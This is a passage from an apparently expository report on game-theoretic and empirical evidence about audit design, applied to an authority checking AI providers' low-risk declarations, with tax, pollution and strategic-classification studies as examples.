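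Suppose the authority and the providers choose their strategies at the same time. In the earlier example, 360 of the 3,300 systems were truly high-risk. Assume their providers know this and face a fine of €1 million if caught lying. If they all lied, the authority would want to check every system, which would make lying too expensive. If none lied, checks would waste money, so the authority would stop checking and lying would become profitable again.

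The only stable outcome is in between. The authority checks 33% of declarations, so providers do equally well by lying or being honest. Of the 360, one in six lies, so 60 of the 3,000 declarations (2%) are wrong. At that rate, the authority does equally well by checking or not checking. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

Write *k* for the cost of a check and *H* for the value of stopping a misclassified system. The false omission rate in equilibrium is then

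r = k / (s × H).

The fine does not appear in this formula. If legislators raised it from €1 million to €5 million, the authority would check 8% of declarations instead of 33%, and 2% of declarations would still be wrong. The higher fine would let the authority check less often, until lying was exactly as attractive as before. Halving the cost of a check, however, would halve the false omission rate. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) gives the solution for any game of this type with two choices on each side, and the violation rate there also depends only on the inspector's payoffs.

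Few authorities can adjust their checks this freely. When the budget is fixed at 300 checks, the size of the fine matters a great deal. With a €1 million fine, 300 checks fall far short of the 33% needed to deter lying, so all 360 providers lie and 11% of the 3,300 declarations are wrong. With a €5 million fine, 300 checks are more than enough, and nobody lies if everyone believes the authority will carry them out.

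### Announcing the check rate in advance

An authority can do better if it makes a *commitment*, a binding announcement of its checking policy before providers choose what to declare. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, pointed out that only the inspector can do this, because a party that has promised to obey cannot openly threaten to break its word.

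Suppose the authority commits to checking 34% of declarations, slightly above the rate needed to deter misreporting when the fine is €1 million. All 360 providers now classify their systems correctly. The register shrinks to 2,940 declarations, none of them wrong, and the authority makes 1,000 checks.

| | Wrong declarations | Cost of checks | Harm from misclassified systems not found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
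| No commitment | 60 | €6.9 million | €23.1 million | €30.0 million |
| Commitment to 34% | 0 | €7.0 million | 0 | €7.0 million |

The authority spends almost the same on checks and avoids all the harm. Providers lose nothing, since lying already cost them €300,000 on average, the same as honesty. *Recursive Inspection Games* proves that this holds generally when the inspector prefers compliance at the deterring rate. The best rate to announce is the one the inspector would have used anyway, and the inspected party responds by complying. Providers are indifferent between lying and honesty at exactly that rate, but the inspector can make honesty the better choice by announcing a slightly higher one.

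The announcement has to be believable, but a provider cannot tell from one year's checks whether the authority kept to 34%. *Recursive Inspection Games* suggests a "roulette wheel" or another random device whose odds outsiders can verify. An authority could publish its check rate before providers file, save a copy of the register, and then publicly draw the entries to check.

Committing first is not always best. Leshem and Tabbach, in *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, study cases where enforcement can still repair the harm. In those cases, an authority that waits can match its effort to the number of violations that occur. This flexibility has some value here too, because an authority that finds a misclassified system can order the provider to fix it. But the authority cannot undo a job rejection from two years earlier, so the case for commitment is stronger when the harm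 comes quickly.

### Tax audits that catch only honest people

After committing to 34%, the authority spends €7 million and finds nothing. Tax economists found the same odd result in the 1980s, when they began to model tax offices that can choose whom to audit based on reported income. *Optimal Tax Enforcement* (McCubbin, 2004) reviews this work for the US Treasury.

Under a cutoff rule that Reinganum and Wilde proposed in 1985, the tax office audits everyone who reports less than a certain income and nobody else. With a cutoff of $50,000, a person who earns $30,000 reports it truthfully, because an audit is certain. A person who earns $200,000 reports $50,000 and is not audited. Every audited return is honest, and all the evasion is in returns that nobody examines. If taxpayers care only about their average gain, this rule still raises more money, net of audit costs, than purely random audits,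 because it forces high earners to report at least $50,000. If they dislike risk, random audits may raise more.

Border and Sobel (1987) allowed a wider range of tax schedules. In their best scheme, the chance of an audit falls as reported wealth rises, and audited people who reported truthfully get a reward. Mookherjee and Png (1989) found that when taxpayers dislike risk, the tax office should generally audit low reports with some probability below 100% and also reward the truthful.

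Providers can report a system only as high-risk or low-risk. No provider gains by falsely declaring a harmless system high-risk, so an authority can check only low-risk declarations. But it should be wary of exempting any type of low-risk declaration from checks. If it checked every system declared to "prepare" an assessment and none declared to perform a "narrow procedural task", liars would claim the narrow task and the authority would find no errors.

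All these schemes assume that the tax office will carry out the audits it announces. But once honest reports have arrived, each audit is a waste of money, and the office is better off cancelling it. Taxpayers can foresee this, so Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, call an announced audit policy an "empty threat" unless something forces the office to carry it out.

Performance targets can make the problem worse. GAO objected that the no-change rate ignores missed errors. McCubbin adds that the rate is misguided if audits improve behaviour, because successful deterrence leaves only honest returns to audit. An authority that had to justify its budget by the number of misclassified systems it found would look worst in the year it deterred all deliberate misreporting. McCubbin accepts that an office with little money and no credible policy may reasonably audit the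 returns that look worst.

A duty to publish an upper confidence bound every year could make the threat of inspection credible. The authority would then need several hundred random checks whether or not it expected to find anything, and it could not cancel them and still publish the bound. On the register, 300 such checks amount to a check rate of 10%, which is enough to deter lying if the fine is €5 million but not if it is €1 million.

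### Mixing honest and strategic providers

Most providers probably do not calculate whether to lie. Graetz and colleagues divide taxpayers into "habitual compliers", who report truthfully whatever the odds of an audit, and strategic ones, who cheat if they would gain from it. In their model, incomes are either high or low, and the tax office sees only the reported income. It then decides whether to audit, without having committed to a policy in advance.

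The office works out how likely a low report is to be false. Applied to the register, with *m* strategic providers of high-risk systems who each lie with probability *v*, the share of false declarations is

m × v / (2,940 + m × v).

With the costs used above, the authority finds checks worthwhile only if this share is at least 2%, which means 60 false declarations.

| Strategic providers among the 360 | Share of them who lie | Wrong declarations | Check rate (fine of €1 million) |
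|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 17% | 60 | 33% |
| 120 | 50% | 60 | 33% |
| 40 | 100% | 40 | 0% |

If two thirds of the strategic providers became honest, the number of lies would not change. The remaining 120 would lie three times as often, because the authority would otherwise have too little reason to check. Further honesty reduces the number of wrong declarations only when fewer than 60 providers are strategic, and the authority then stops checking. A campaign to make providers more honest might therefore achieve little unless the authority also committed to its check rate.

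Fines work differently in this model because the tax office wants revenue and keeps what it collects. If an audit costs $500 and a false report yields $10,000 in tax and fines, 5% of low reports are false in equilibrium. Doubling the yield would make audits more attractive and cut the share to 2.5%. For the same reason, Graetz and colleagues find that a higher tax on high incomes reduces evasion. An AI authority that cares only about the people affected would not find audits more attractive because fines were higher.

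The basic model assumes that audits always reveal true income, that the office can afford as many as it wants, and that taxpayers know its strategy. It also leaves out people who would comply only if they thought others did, though Graetz and colleagues believe such people exist.

### When liars can choose what to write

A risk score helps find honest errors partly because the providers who make them do not write their declarations with the score in mind, as providers who misreport on purpose would. Computer scientists call this problem *strategic classification*, in which people change the information an algorithm sees to get a better decision.

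Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, consider an agency that gives a benefit to everyone whose score passes a threshold. The agency already knows some facts about each applicant, such as welfare payments received, and relies on the applicant for others, such as past drug use. It can audit a limited number of people, and anyone caught lying loses the benefit and pays a fine. They assume that the agency announces its audit policy before applicants report, lying takes no money or effort, audits always find the truth, and everybody knows how common each type of applicant is.

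Their main theorem identifies the policy that minimises the temptation to lie. The agency should ignore reports that must be true, audit any that must be false, and audit all others above the threshold with equal probability. Every successful lie earns the same benefit, so if the agency audited one kind of report less often, liars would submit that kind. Shifting audits towards it would reduce the largest gain from lying until the probabilities were equal.

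In general, the agency may find it very hard to work out which reports must be true, or whether its budget is large enough to make everyone honest. Estornell and colleagues prove that the problem can be intractable even with two applicants if the scoring rule is complicated enough, although simulation gives a good approximation in many cases. The problem is also harder when the benefit is scarce and only the highest scorers get it. An exemption from the high-risk class is not scarce, and almost any declaration on the register could be a lie, so the theorem suggests something close to a simple random sample.

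This conflicts with the mixed plan for using a risk score, which assigned 200 checks to 300 flagged declarations and 100 to the other 2,700. An unflagged declaration has a 3.7% chance of being checked. With a fine of €5 million, a lie that avoids the flag costs the provider about €137,000 on average, much less than the €300,000 it costs to be honest. Spreading the 300 checks evenly would deter that provider from lying but would find fewer honest mistakes.

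The authority can compromise by using the deterring rate as its minimum inclusion probability. It would check 219 of the unflagged declarations, just over 8%, and use the remaining 81 checks on flagged ones. If all 60 errors were honest mistakes, the sample would include about 13 of them, compared with 6 under equal-chance selection and 31 under the mixed plan. A score based on facts that providers cannot rewrite, such as user complaints, leaves less room for this kind of evasion.

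In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) let the decision maker set the scoring rule and the audits together. They model a lender that scores applicants on income, a credential and self-reported assets. In one example, earning the credential costs an applicant 0.6 units. Faking the asset figure costs 0.2, and the applicant loses another 2 if the lender detects it. At a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. At 40% it is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

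The paper's condition for deterrence generalizes the formula at the beginning of this section. The chance of detection times the loss from detection must be at least as large as the saving from faking. The scoring rule affects how much auditing is needed only through the savings it creates for those who fake, so a lender can keep using an easily faked figure if it audits that figure often enough.

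When people differ in how much they could lose, the best uniform audit rate usually deters only those with the most to lose. The decision maker raises the rate until deterring a few more people would cost more than it is worth. On the register, a uniform 10% rate deters a firm that faces a fine of €5 million but not one that faces €300,000. Some lying will remain even under the best policy, so finding a few liars does not prove the authority chose the wrong rate.

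McCubbin notes that simple economic models favour very high fines and few audits, because fines appear to cost nothing to impose. But courts may hesitate to convict when penalties are severe, and some errors are honest. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, audits sometimes produce false accusations. A firm that does not bear the harm from these accusations chooses the harshest penalty and the fewest audits the law allows, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more audits. An authority that has to state an error rate has another reason to prefer audits, since fines provide no evidence about how many declarations are wrong.

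These results come from theory and simulations, with no data on real applicants. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that people know the audit rates, act once, and are as likely to be caught for a small fake as for a large one. If audit rates are secret, people respond to the rate they imagine, so an authority loses much of the deterrent effect of its checks when providers underestimate how often it checks.

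### Whether a random-sample bound survives liars

The arithmetic of random sampling is the same for lies as for mistakes, so an upper confidence bound can hold even against providers who lie. But it holds only if the list is complete, the draw is unpredictable, the figure for sensitivity is correct and the population does not change.

Dishonest providers can leave the register incomplete by staying off it. Suppose the fine is €5 million and the authority checks 10% of declarations. A false declaration then costs €371,000 on average, so it does not pay. If the authority finds and checks only 1% of unregistered systems, staying off the register costs about €37,000. If there are 60 dishonest providers, they will therefore stay off the register rather than comply. With s at 70%, a sample of 300 checks that found no misclassified systems would support an upper bound of about 1.4% on the misclassification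 rate. That bound would be correct for the register, but all 60 misclassified systems would still be in use.

Graetz and colleagues describe the same gap in the random tax audits of their time, which generally missed people who filed no return at all. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show why such a gap also weakens deterrence. A person with two ways to cheat becomes honest only when neither is worthwhile, so blocking one may achieve nothing. Choosing which combinations to block with a limited number of audits is computationally hard in general, but an authority faces only two main ways to cheat and needs a credible chance of detecting both.

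Providers must not be able to predict, when they file, which entries the authority will check. If the authority checked every tenth entry, a provider with several systems could file a harmless one in each position due for a check. All 300 checks could then be clean while 60 of the other 2,700 declarations were wrong, which would put the true rate at 2%, above the stated limit of 1.4%. The authority can safely announce the check rate, because a provider that knows its chance of selection still does not know whether it will be selected.

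Providers can also react after they are selected but before they are checked. A provider asked for its assessment might switch off a ranking feature, or withdraw the declaration and register the system as high-risk. If the authority then counted the declaration as correct or drew a replacement, the sample would understate the share of wrong declarations in the register. The authority should instead judge whether each declaration was correct on the date its copy was saved, and count a withdrawal as an error unless the provider can show that the declaration was right.

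Sensitivity is the hardest of the four to defend because dishonest providers partly control it. The table shows what 300 clean checks on the register of 3,000 can establish.

| True sensitivity | Upper bound on wrong declarations |
|---|---|
| 70% | 41 (1.4%) |
| 20% | 148 (4.9%) |
| 5% | about 600 (20%) |

An authority that assumes its checks catch 70% of false declarations will announce that at most 1.4% of systems are wrongly declared low-risk. But if liars have learned to write documents that pass four checks out of five, the evidence only supports a limit of 4.9%. Choosing systems at random does not correct this error. Graetz and colleagues make the same point about cash income, because estimates based on random audits miss whatever taxpayers hide from the auditor.

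Planting files with known errors is too easy a test of whether inspectors can catch deliberate misreporting. A harder test would give a few specialists a clearly high-risk system and ask them to document it as harmless, using everything a provider could know about the checks. The authority could use the resulting sensitivity to calculate its bound, and compare that with a bound that assumes ordinary mistakes. A dishonest provider with more at stake might still evade detection better than the specialists.

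The population also has to stay the same, but changing the check rate can change it. A sample may contain no errors because providers expected a 10% check rate. Suppose the authority takes this result as proof that the register is safe and cuts its checks to 100 (3.3%) the following year. With a fine of €5 million, a lie then costs only about €124,000 on average, so all 360 providers of high-risk systems gain by lying. If they all did, 11% of 3,300 declarations would be wrong. The 100 checks would probably reveal the change, since they would find seven or eight errors on average, but by then the systems would already be in use. The old bound is still correct for the old register, but it doesn't justify a lower check rate, because nobody has observed how providers behave under one.

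## Repeated inspection: timing, past record and learning the selection rule

An authority that inspects the same providers year after year can use one year's results to decide whom to check the next. Providers also learn when inspectors come and which declarations are picked, and can change what they file.

### A stricter group for providers caught once

In a one-off game, a provider lies whenever the average penalty is lower than the cost of honesty. Yet many firms seem to obey environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington suggested a reason. A regulator can divide firms into a lenient group and a strict one, move firms it catches breaking the rules into the strict group, and give them a chance to return if it later finds them compliant.

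Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, turned this into a laboratory game. The game's payoffs, read as thousands of euros, suit a small AI provider. Suppose the provider launches a new high-risk system every year, and classifying it correctly costs €200,000. Falsely declaring it low-risk costs nothing unless a check exposes the lie, in which case the provider pays only the fine.

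| | Lenient group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a check | 20% | 50% |
| Fine | €50,000 | €300,000 |
| Average fine for a lie | €10,000 | €150,000 |

A provider that thought only about the current year would lie in both groups, since even €150,000 is less than €200,000. But an honest provider in the strict group also has a chance of leaving it. If the authority releases 90% of the providers it checks and finds honest, that chance is 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% a year.

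Suppose a provider always lies and values a euro next year at 90 cents today. Its future fines amount to €1.5 million in the strict group and €1 million in the lenient one. A 45% chance of moving to the lenient group next year is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.45 × €500,000 = €202,500. Honesty also avoids the average fine of €150,000, so it pays as long as it costs less than €352,500. Economists call this added incentive *leverage*.

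The provider still lies whenever it is in the lenient group, where it spends 69% of its time. If all 360 providers of truly high-risk systems did this, about 249 low-risk declarations would be wrong at any given time, or 7.8% of the register. That is lower than the 11% that would be wrong if they all lied all the time, but still too high for an authority that wants to state a limit of 5%.

*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) shows that splitting firms into two groups has no advantage when the goal is full compliance, because a firm that never breaks the rules has no reason to fear the strict group. When the goal is partial compliance, this can require many fewer checks. The table applies Friesen's model to the 360 providers and another 2,940 with harmless systems, with a maximum fine of €300,000.

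| Policy | Honest providers among the 360 | Checks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Check 67% of all low-risk declarations | 360 | 1,960 |
| Check 67% in a fixed group of providers, none elsewhere | 111 | about 600 |
| Two groups, 20% and 50% | 111 | about 690 |
| Two groups, 5% and 39%, no fine in the lenient group | 111 | about 200 |
| Random transfer to a strict group with 30% checks | 111 | about 300 |

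The last policy is Friesen's own proposal. The authority never checks the lenient group, but moves some of its members into the strict group at random and releases them once a check finds them honest. This policy would need the fewest checks if every provider had a high-risk system. On the register, most of the providers the authority moves have harmless systems, so the policy needs more checks than the 5% and 39% scheme. It also provides no evidence about the lenient group, where all the lying happens, whereas a 5% check rate there is enough for a weighted estimate.

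People respond less sharply than the model predicts. Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students play the game. At a compliance cost of 200, the model predicted that raising the chance of release after a clean check from 10% to 90% would cut violations in the strict group from 100% to zero, but they fell from 81% to 37%. An authority that set its check rates exactly at the break-even point would therefore probably get less honesty than it had calculated.

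Evidence from regulation also suggests that escalation works. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, fitted a model of plants and their regulator to US pollution enforcement data. They estimate that ending escalation would raise pollution damage by 164% if total fines stayed the same. That figure depends on how well the model predicts behaviour under an untried policy.

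However, a regulator should not neglect firms with good records. Shimshack and Ward (2018) found that under the US Clean Water Act, an extra sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators. Threatening firms that seldom break the rules costs regulators little because they seldom have to carry out the threat. This is a reason to keep a fine in the lenient group, even though the cheapest version of the model has none.

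### Greenberg's third group

Joseph Greenberg reached a stronger result for taxes four years before Harrington. *Avoiding tax avoidance* (1984) describes a scheme that lets a tax office make evasion as rare as it likes on a given budget.

People in a small first group face a fairly high chance of an audit. Those caught cheating move to a large second group, where the chance is low. Anyone audited there returns to the first group if found honest and moves to a third group if caught cheating. The office audits everyone in the third group every year, and nobody ever leaves it.

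Suppose the office audits 50% of the first group and 2% of the second. People in the first group cheat, but those in the second are honest because they fear being moved to the third. At any time, only about 4% of taxpayers are in the first group and cheating, and the office audits about 4% of returns.

The scheme works only if taxpayers are extremely patient. With these audit rates and no fines, a taxpayer who discounts future costs by more than about 0.08% a year would cheat in the second group too. The threat is also hard to believe, because the office would want to cancel audits of a third group that had every reason to be honest.

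False accusations would ruin the scheme. Cason and Gangadharan note that if inspectors sometimes mistake a compliant firm for a violator, every firm eventually ends up in the third group.

### Errors, new names and larger fines

Providers can leave Harrington's strict group, so wrongly placing one there does less lasting damage, but such mistakes could still fill the group with honest providers. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 declarations are wrong, and the authority checks 20% of all declarations using a document check that catches 60% of wrong declarations and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. Each year it would move about 29 honest providers into the strict group and only seven whose declarations were wrong. The authority should therefore confirm every apparent error with a thorough check before moving a provider.

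A provider can also escape its record by registering under a new name. With the numbers from the laboratory game, a provider that lies only when in the lenient group is about €277,000 better off in that group than in the strict one, which is far more than it costs to set up a new company. The authority could track owners and products instead of company names, or start every newcomer in the strict group. The second option removes the incentive to change names but puts an extra burden on honest new firms.

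Leverage matters most when the law caps fines at a low level. If the authority could fine the provider slightly more than €1 million, a 20% chance of inspection for everyone would be enough to make honesty worth €200,000 to the provider. The AI Act caps fines much lower for small firms than for large ones, so the authority may need two groups only for small firms, provided courts actually impose large fines on large firms.

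Friesen reports two other criticisms of the scheme: firms with identical costs end up complying to different degrees, which wastes money and may seem unfair, and the scheme may fail if the regulator does not know those costs. In the example, a provider would lie even in the strict group if honesty cost it €400,000.

### Fixed dates or random ones

A 10% chance of a check every year can deter a provider more consistently than a check every ten years on a known date, which leaves it little to fear for most of that time. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) explains when this argument for random checks holds. In the paper's model, a firm's quality changes over time, partly through its own effort, and a regulator has to inspect the firm to find out its current quality.

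A regulator should inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment, if it mainly wants firms to make an effort. If it mainly wants to know their current quality, it should inspect at regular intervals, because an inspection soon after the last one reveals little. Varas and colleagues give restaurant hygiene as an example of the first case and aircraft safety as an example of the second.

A regulator with both aims should leave a firm alone for a fixed period after each inspection. When that period ends, the regulator should inspect some firms immediately and put the others into a pool from which it draws at random. An AI authority that publishes a yearly bound should give recently checked declarations a lower chance of selection instead of exempting them. Otherwise a provider could add a high-risk feature the day after a check, knowing it would not be checked again during the exemption.

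The case for random dates is weaker when misconduct leaves lasting evidence, because fixed dates may then deter it just as well. A restaurant can clean its kitchen the night before a scheduled inspection, but a provider that ran a ranking feature for two years may have left logs, contracts and old software versions, so an inspection can expose its false low-risk declaration long afterwards.

Whether random or fixed inspection dates are better then depends on how misconduct affects the life of the project. A bank that takes excessive risks may fail before a distant inspection, so the prospect of that inspection does little to deter it. Random inspections deter it at lower cost because some come early. A start-up that spends its investors' money without pursuing the promised breakthrough makes its project last longer, and fixed dates deter this at lower cost. A misclassified AI system is probably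 closer to the bank, because a complaint or scandal can end its use at any time. Even with random inspections, an authority should leave some time between checks that can miss evidence, since an immediate repeat will usually miss the same things.

### Air pollution on unmonitored days

Air pollution monitoring in the US provides evidence that people exploit predictable checks. Many official sites measure airborne particles only every sixth day, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announces the whole year's dates in advance. Measuring daily would raise a site's annual cost from $21,000 to $41,000, according to the agency's 1993 figures.

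Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) used satellite data to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites between 2001 and 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's average in the previous month was above the annual legal limit, and disappeared when recent pollution was far below it.

Zou's other comparisons make chance or weather an unlikely explanation. No gap appeared around sites that measured every day. After a site that measured every sixth day closed, the gap around it disappeared because pollution rose on the days it had monitored. This suggests people had been cutting pollution briefly for the monitor instead of moving it to other days. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and could have been due to chance, although Zou still found signs of gaming at those far from a daily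 monitor.

Local governments were probably involved, since they face penalties when a county exceeds the limit. They can issue warnings to ask residents to drive less and save energy, and these were 10% more likely to begin on monitored days. That increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou studied, so warnings cannot explain the whole gap.

An average gap of 1.6% is small, but the gap was largest where an honest measurement mattered most. AI providers could probably respond more strongly to a published timetable, because switching off a feature for a day is easier than reducing a city's traffic. An authority also has no equivalent of satellite data to show what happens between checks, so it would need usage logs for the whole period and some assurance that the provider has not edited them.

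### How a known risk score loses its value

Providers can also learn which declarations attract checks. Suppose the criteria leak for the invented score that flags 300 of the 3,000 declarations, including 45 of the 60 wrong ones. Each year, a third of the providers whose wrong declarations were flagged reword them to avoid the flag. New errors replace those the authority corrects, so the number of wrong declarations stays at 60. The score still flags 300 declarations, and the authority still checks 200 of them and 100 others.

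| Year | Wrong and flagged | Wrong and unflagged | Errors found on average | Typical sampling error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 15 | 31 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 21 | 28 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 15 | 32 |
| 4 | 13 | 47 | 11 | 35 |

An authority that looked only at flagged declarations would see their error rate fall from 15% to 4%, and might conclude that providers had become more honest. Randomly checking unflagged declarations prevents this mistake on average, since the weighted estimate still centres on 60, but it reveals the change slowly. In the fourth year, the authority would find an average of 1.7 errors in its 100 random checks, with a 17% chance of finding none. If it instead drew all 300 declarations with equal probability, it would find about six errors every year, however providers worded their declarations.

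Keeping the score secret slows the decline, but the checks still reveal information about it. Suppose a consultant files 20 declarations with one wording and 20 with another, and only the first wording triggers the flag. The authority would check about 13 of the first 20 and probably one or none of the others. After one year, the consultant could work out which wording to use. The authority can make this harder by narrowing the gap between the two check rates, but it will then find fewer errors.

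Retraining the score helps only if the authority has examples of the new wording. It gets hardly any from checking flagged declarations, because the reworded declarations are no longer flagged. Over the four years, its 400 checks of unflagged declarations would find about five errors. That is too few to train a new model, but staff might notice that several share a consultant or a phrase, and search the register for others like them.

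### A simulation of firms that game repeated audits

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that reports a percentage describing its system's performance every six months for six years, for a total of 12 rounds. The auditor first chooses a policy for all 12 rounds, and the firm then chooses a reporting strategy. In an audit, the auditor sees the true figure and raises an alarm if the reported figure differs from it by more than a margin allowed for chance.

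The five dishonest strategies are to report old figures, add five percentage points every time, choose the most flattering of several estimates, base an inflated report on fewer cases, or inflate only the reports that the auditor will not check. The five audit policies are a single audit, an audit every third round, audits in four randomly chosen rounds, regular audits with a minimum number of cases, and audits that become more frequent after a suspicious result.

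Every policy caught the firm that always added five points. Random audits caught it earliest on average, and a single audit took longest. But when the firm knew the exact audit dates, it could report honestly on those dates and inflate the rest, and no policy caught it. Choosing the dates at random did not help if the auditor published them in advance. Escalation did not help either, because no audit produced a suspicious result to trigger it.

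Burnat and Davidson then kept the random dates secret. They tested one firm that inflated every report and another that guessed the dates and reported honestly only on those. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs. An authority can therefore publish its policy and its check rate, as long as it keeps the draw secret until providers have filed.

Frequent audits do not make up for small samples. When the true figure is around 50%, the margin allowed for chance is about three percentage points with 1,000 cases and ten with 100. A firm that cut its sample from 1,000 to 100 could therefore add five points to its reported figure without raising an alarm, even if the auditor checked every round. Only the policy with a minimum of 500 cases caught this strategy, and it would also flag an honest firm that had only 100 cases to report.

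The simulation does not estimate how often real firms use these strategies. Burnat and Davidson chose the size of the inflation and the sample sizes so that the strategies would work, and they gave the firm no costs or profits, so the simulation cannot show which strategy it would prefer. Their auditor also learns the truth whenever it inspects. An authority checking AI declarations would have to ask for the evidence first, and should specify in advance how many logs or test results a provider must supply.

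## What field experiments show about audits and honesty

The game theory of inspection assumes that people weigh the chance of a check against the penalty. Field experiments test whether real taxpayers and factory owners behave that way. In these experiments, an authority randomly chooses some of the people it regulates to check or warn, and treats the rest as usual. Because the choice is random, a later difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the check or the warning.

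### Audits and warning letters for taxpayers

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied over 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The tax office thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. The first year's audits measured how much people cheated, and the second year's returns showed whether an audit or a letter changed what they reported.

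The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks and other third parties report directly to the tax office, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reports. Past audits and threatening letters both raised self-reported income, and neither affected income that third parties reported. Overall evasion was modest, largely because third parties report most Danish income.

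A low-risk declaration is closer to self-reported income, because the register contains only the provider's account of what the system is for. An authority could partly substitute for third-party reports by asking deployers what they use an exempt system to do. The Danish figures suggest this could matter more than warning letters. However, Kleven and colleagues did not assign third-party reporting at random, and wage earners may differ in other ways from people who run businesses.

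In 1995, 1,724 randomly selected Minnesota taxpayers received a letter warning that the returns they were about to file would be "closely examined". Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, compared them with people who got no letter. Relative to that comparison group, low and middle earners paid more tax than the year before, and the effect was much stronger among those with more opportunity to evade. But high earners reported sharply less income relative to the same group, according to *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 1998).

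One suggested explanation is that wealthy taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation. Someone with $100,000 of arguably taxable income might normally report half of it. If an audit is certain, the same person might report none, expecting to settle somewhere in the middle. This would account for the result, but the letter experiment could not test it.

AI providers with good lawyers probably resemble the high earners. A provider with a defensible reading of "no significant risk" may react to an announced check by strengthening its written case instead of reclassifying its system. The announcement would then prompt corrections to careless declarations but make doubtful ones harder to overturn.

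### What people learn from a weak audit

The Danish experiment measured the effect of an audit on the following year's return, so it cannot show how soon the effect fades. Whether an audit makes people more honest may depend on how much undeclared income it detects. In a laboratory game described in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, Kasper and Alm varied the share of undeclared income that audits detected. Effective audits made participants more honest afterwards, and ineffective ones made them less honest. The reaction was strongest among people who had been relatively honest before the audit.

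Laboratory games lack the stakes of a real tax bill, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would make document checks a weaker deterrent. If a document check catches one deliberate misreport in five, the other four providers learn that their wording works. In the earlier example with a €5 million fine, an authority could deter lying by checking 8% of declarations if providers believed its checks caught 70% of lies. If they learned from experience that the figure was 20%, the authority would have to check 28%.

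### Auditors whom the audited firm pays

Understaffed authorities may want private firms to do some of the checking. In New York City, employers covered by Local Law 144 already choose and pay the auditors of their hiring tools. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows what can go wrong with this arrangement and how far a regulator can fix it.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Plants reported paying about $480 for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples cost about $800 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

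In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly put about half of 473 plants under different audit rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

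The researchers also arranged back-checks at plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where a false figure would look plausible and attract little attention.

Across all pollutants, the results for the two groups imply the following:

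| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Highest possible sensitivity of the auditors | 35% | 86% |

The last row assumes that every violation the auditors reported was real. If 300 random checks on the register of 3,000 declarations found no errors, raising sensitivity from 35% to 86% would lower the upper confidence bound on the error rate from about 2.8% to about 1.1%.

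The new rules did not work by attracting better people. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at the plants with the new rules. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had its own effect.

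Six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, though a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, and almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator's penalties explain why, since honest reports changed behaviour only where a penalty was likely. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over.

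An AI authority could copy the random assignment and central payment fairly easily, but back-checks would work less well. In Gujarat, where over 40% of readings exceeded the limit, ten back-checks would almost certainly expose someone who approved everything. Now suppose an AI assessor approves 50 declarations without reading them, and the authority re-examines ten. If 2% of declarations are wrong, the authority has only an 18% chance of finding any error among the ten. To catch such assessors reliably, it would have to include declarations it knows to be wrong among those it gives each assessor.

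### Plants that claimed the rules did not apply

The Gujarat experiment also involved legal classification. Whether a plant needed an audit depended on what it produced, how much waste water it discharged and where the water went. Some dye makers were exempt if they discharged less than 25,000 litres a day. The regulator had no definitive list of plants that needed audits. Duflo and colleagues started with 633 that seemed to qualify and dropped 160 after collecting better information.

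Even among the remaining 473, between 26% and 36% of each group filed no audit in a given year. Some had closed or changed products, some disputed that the duty applied to them, and some risked a penalty. The new rules greatly improved the reports that reached the regulator but made no detectable difference to the share that filed.

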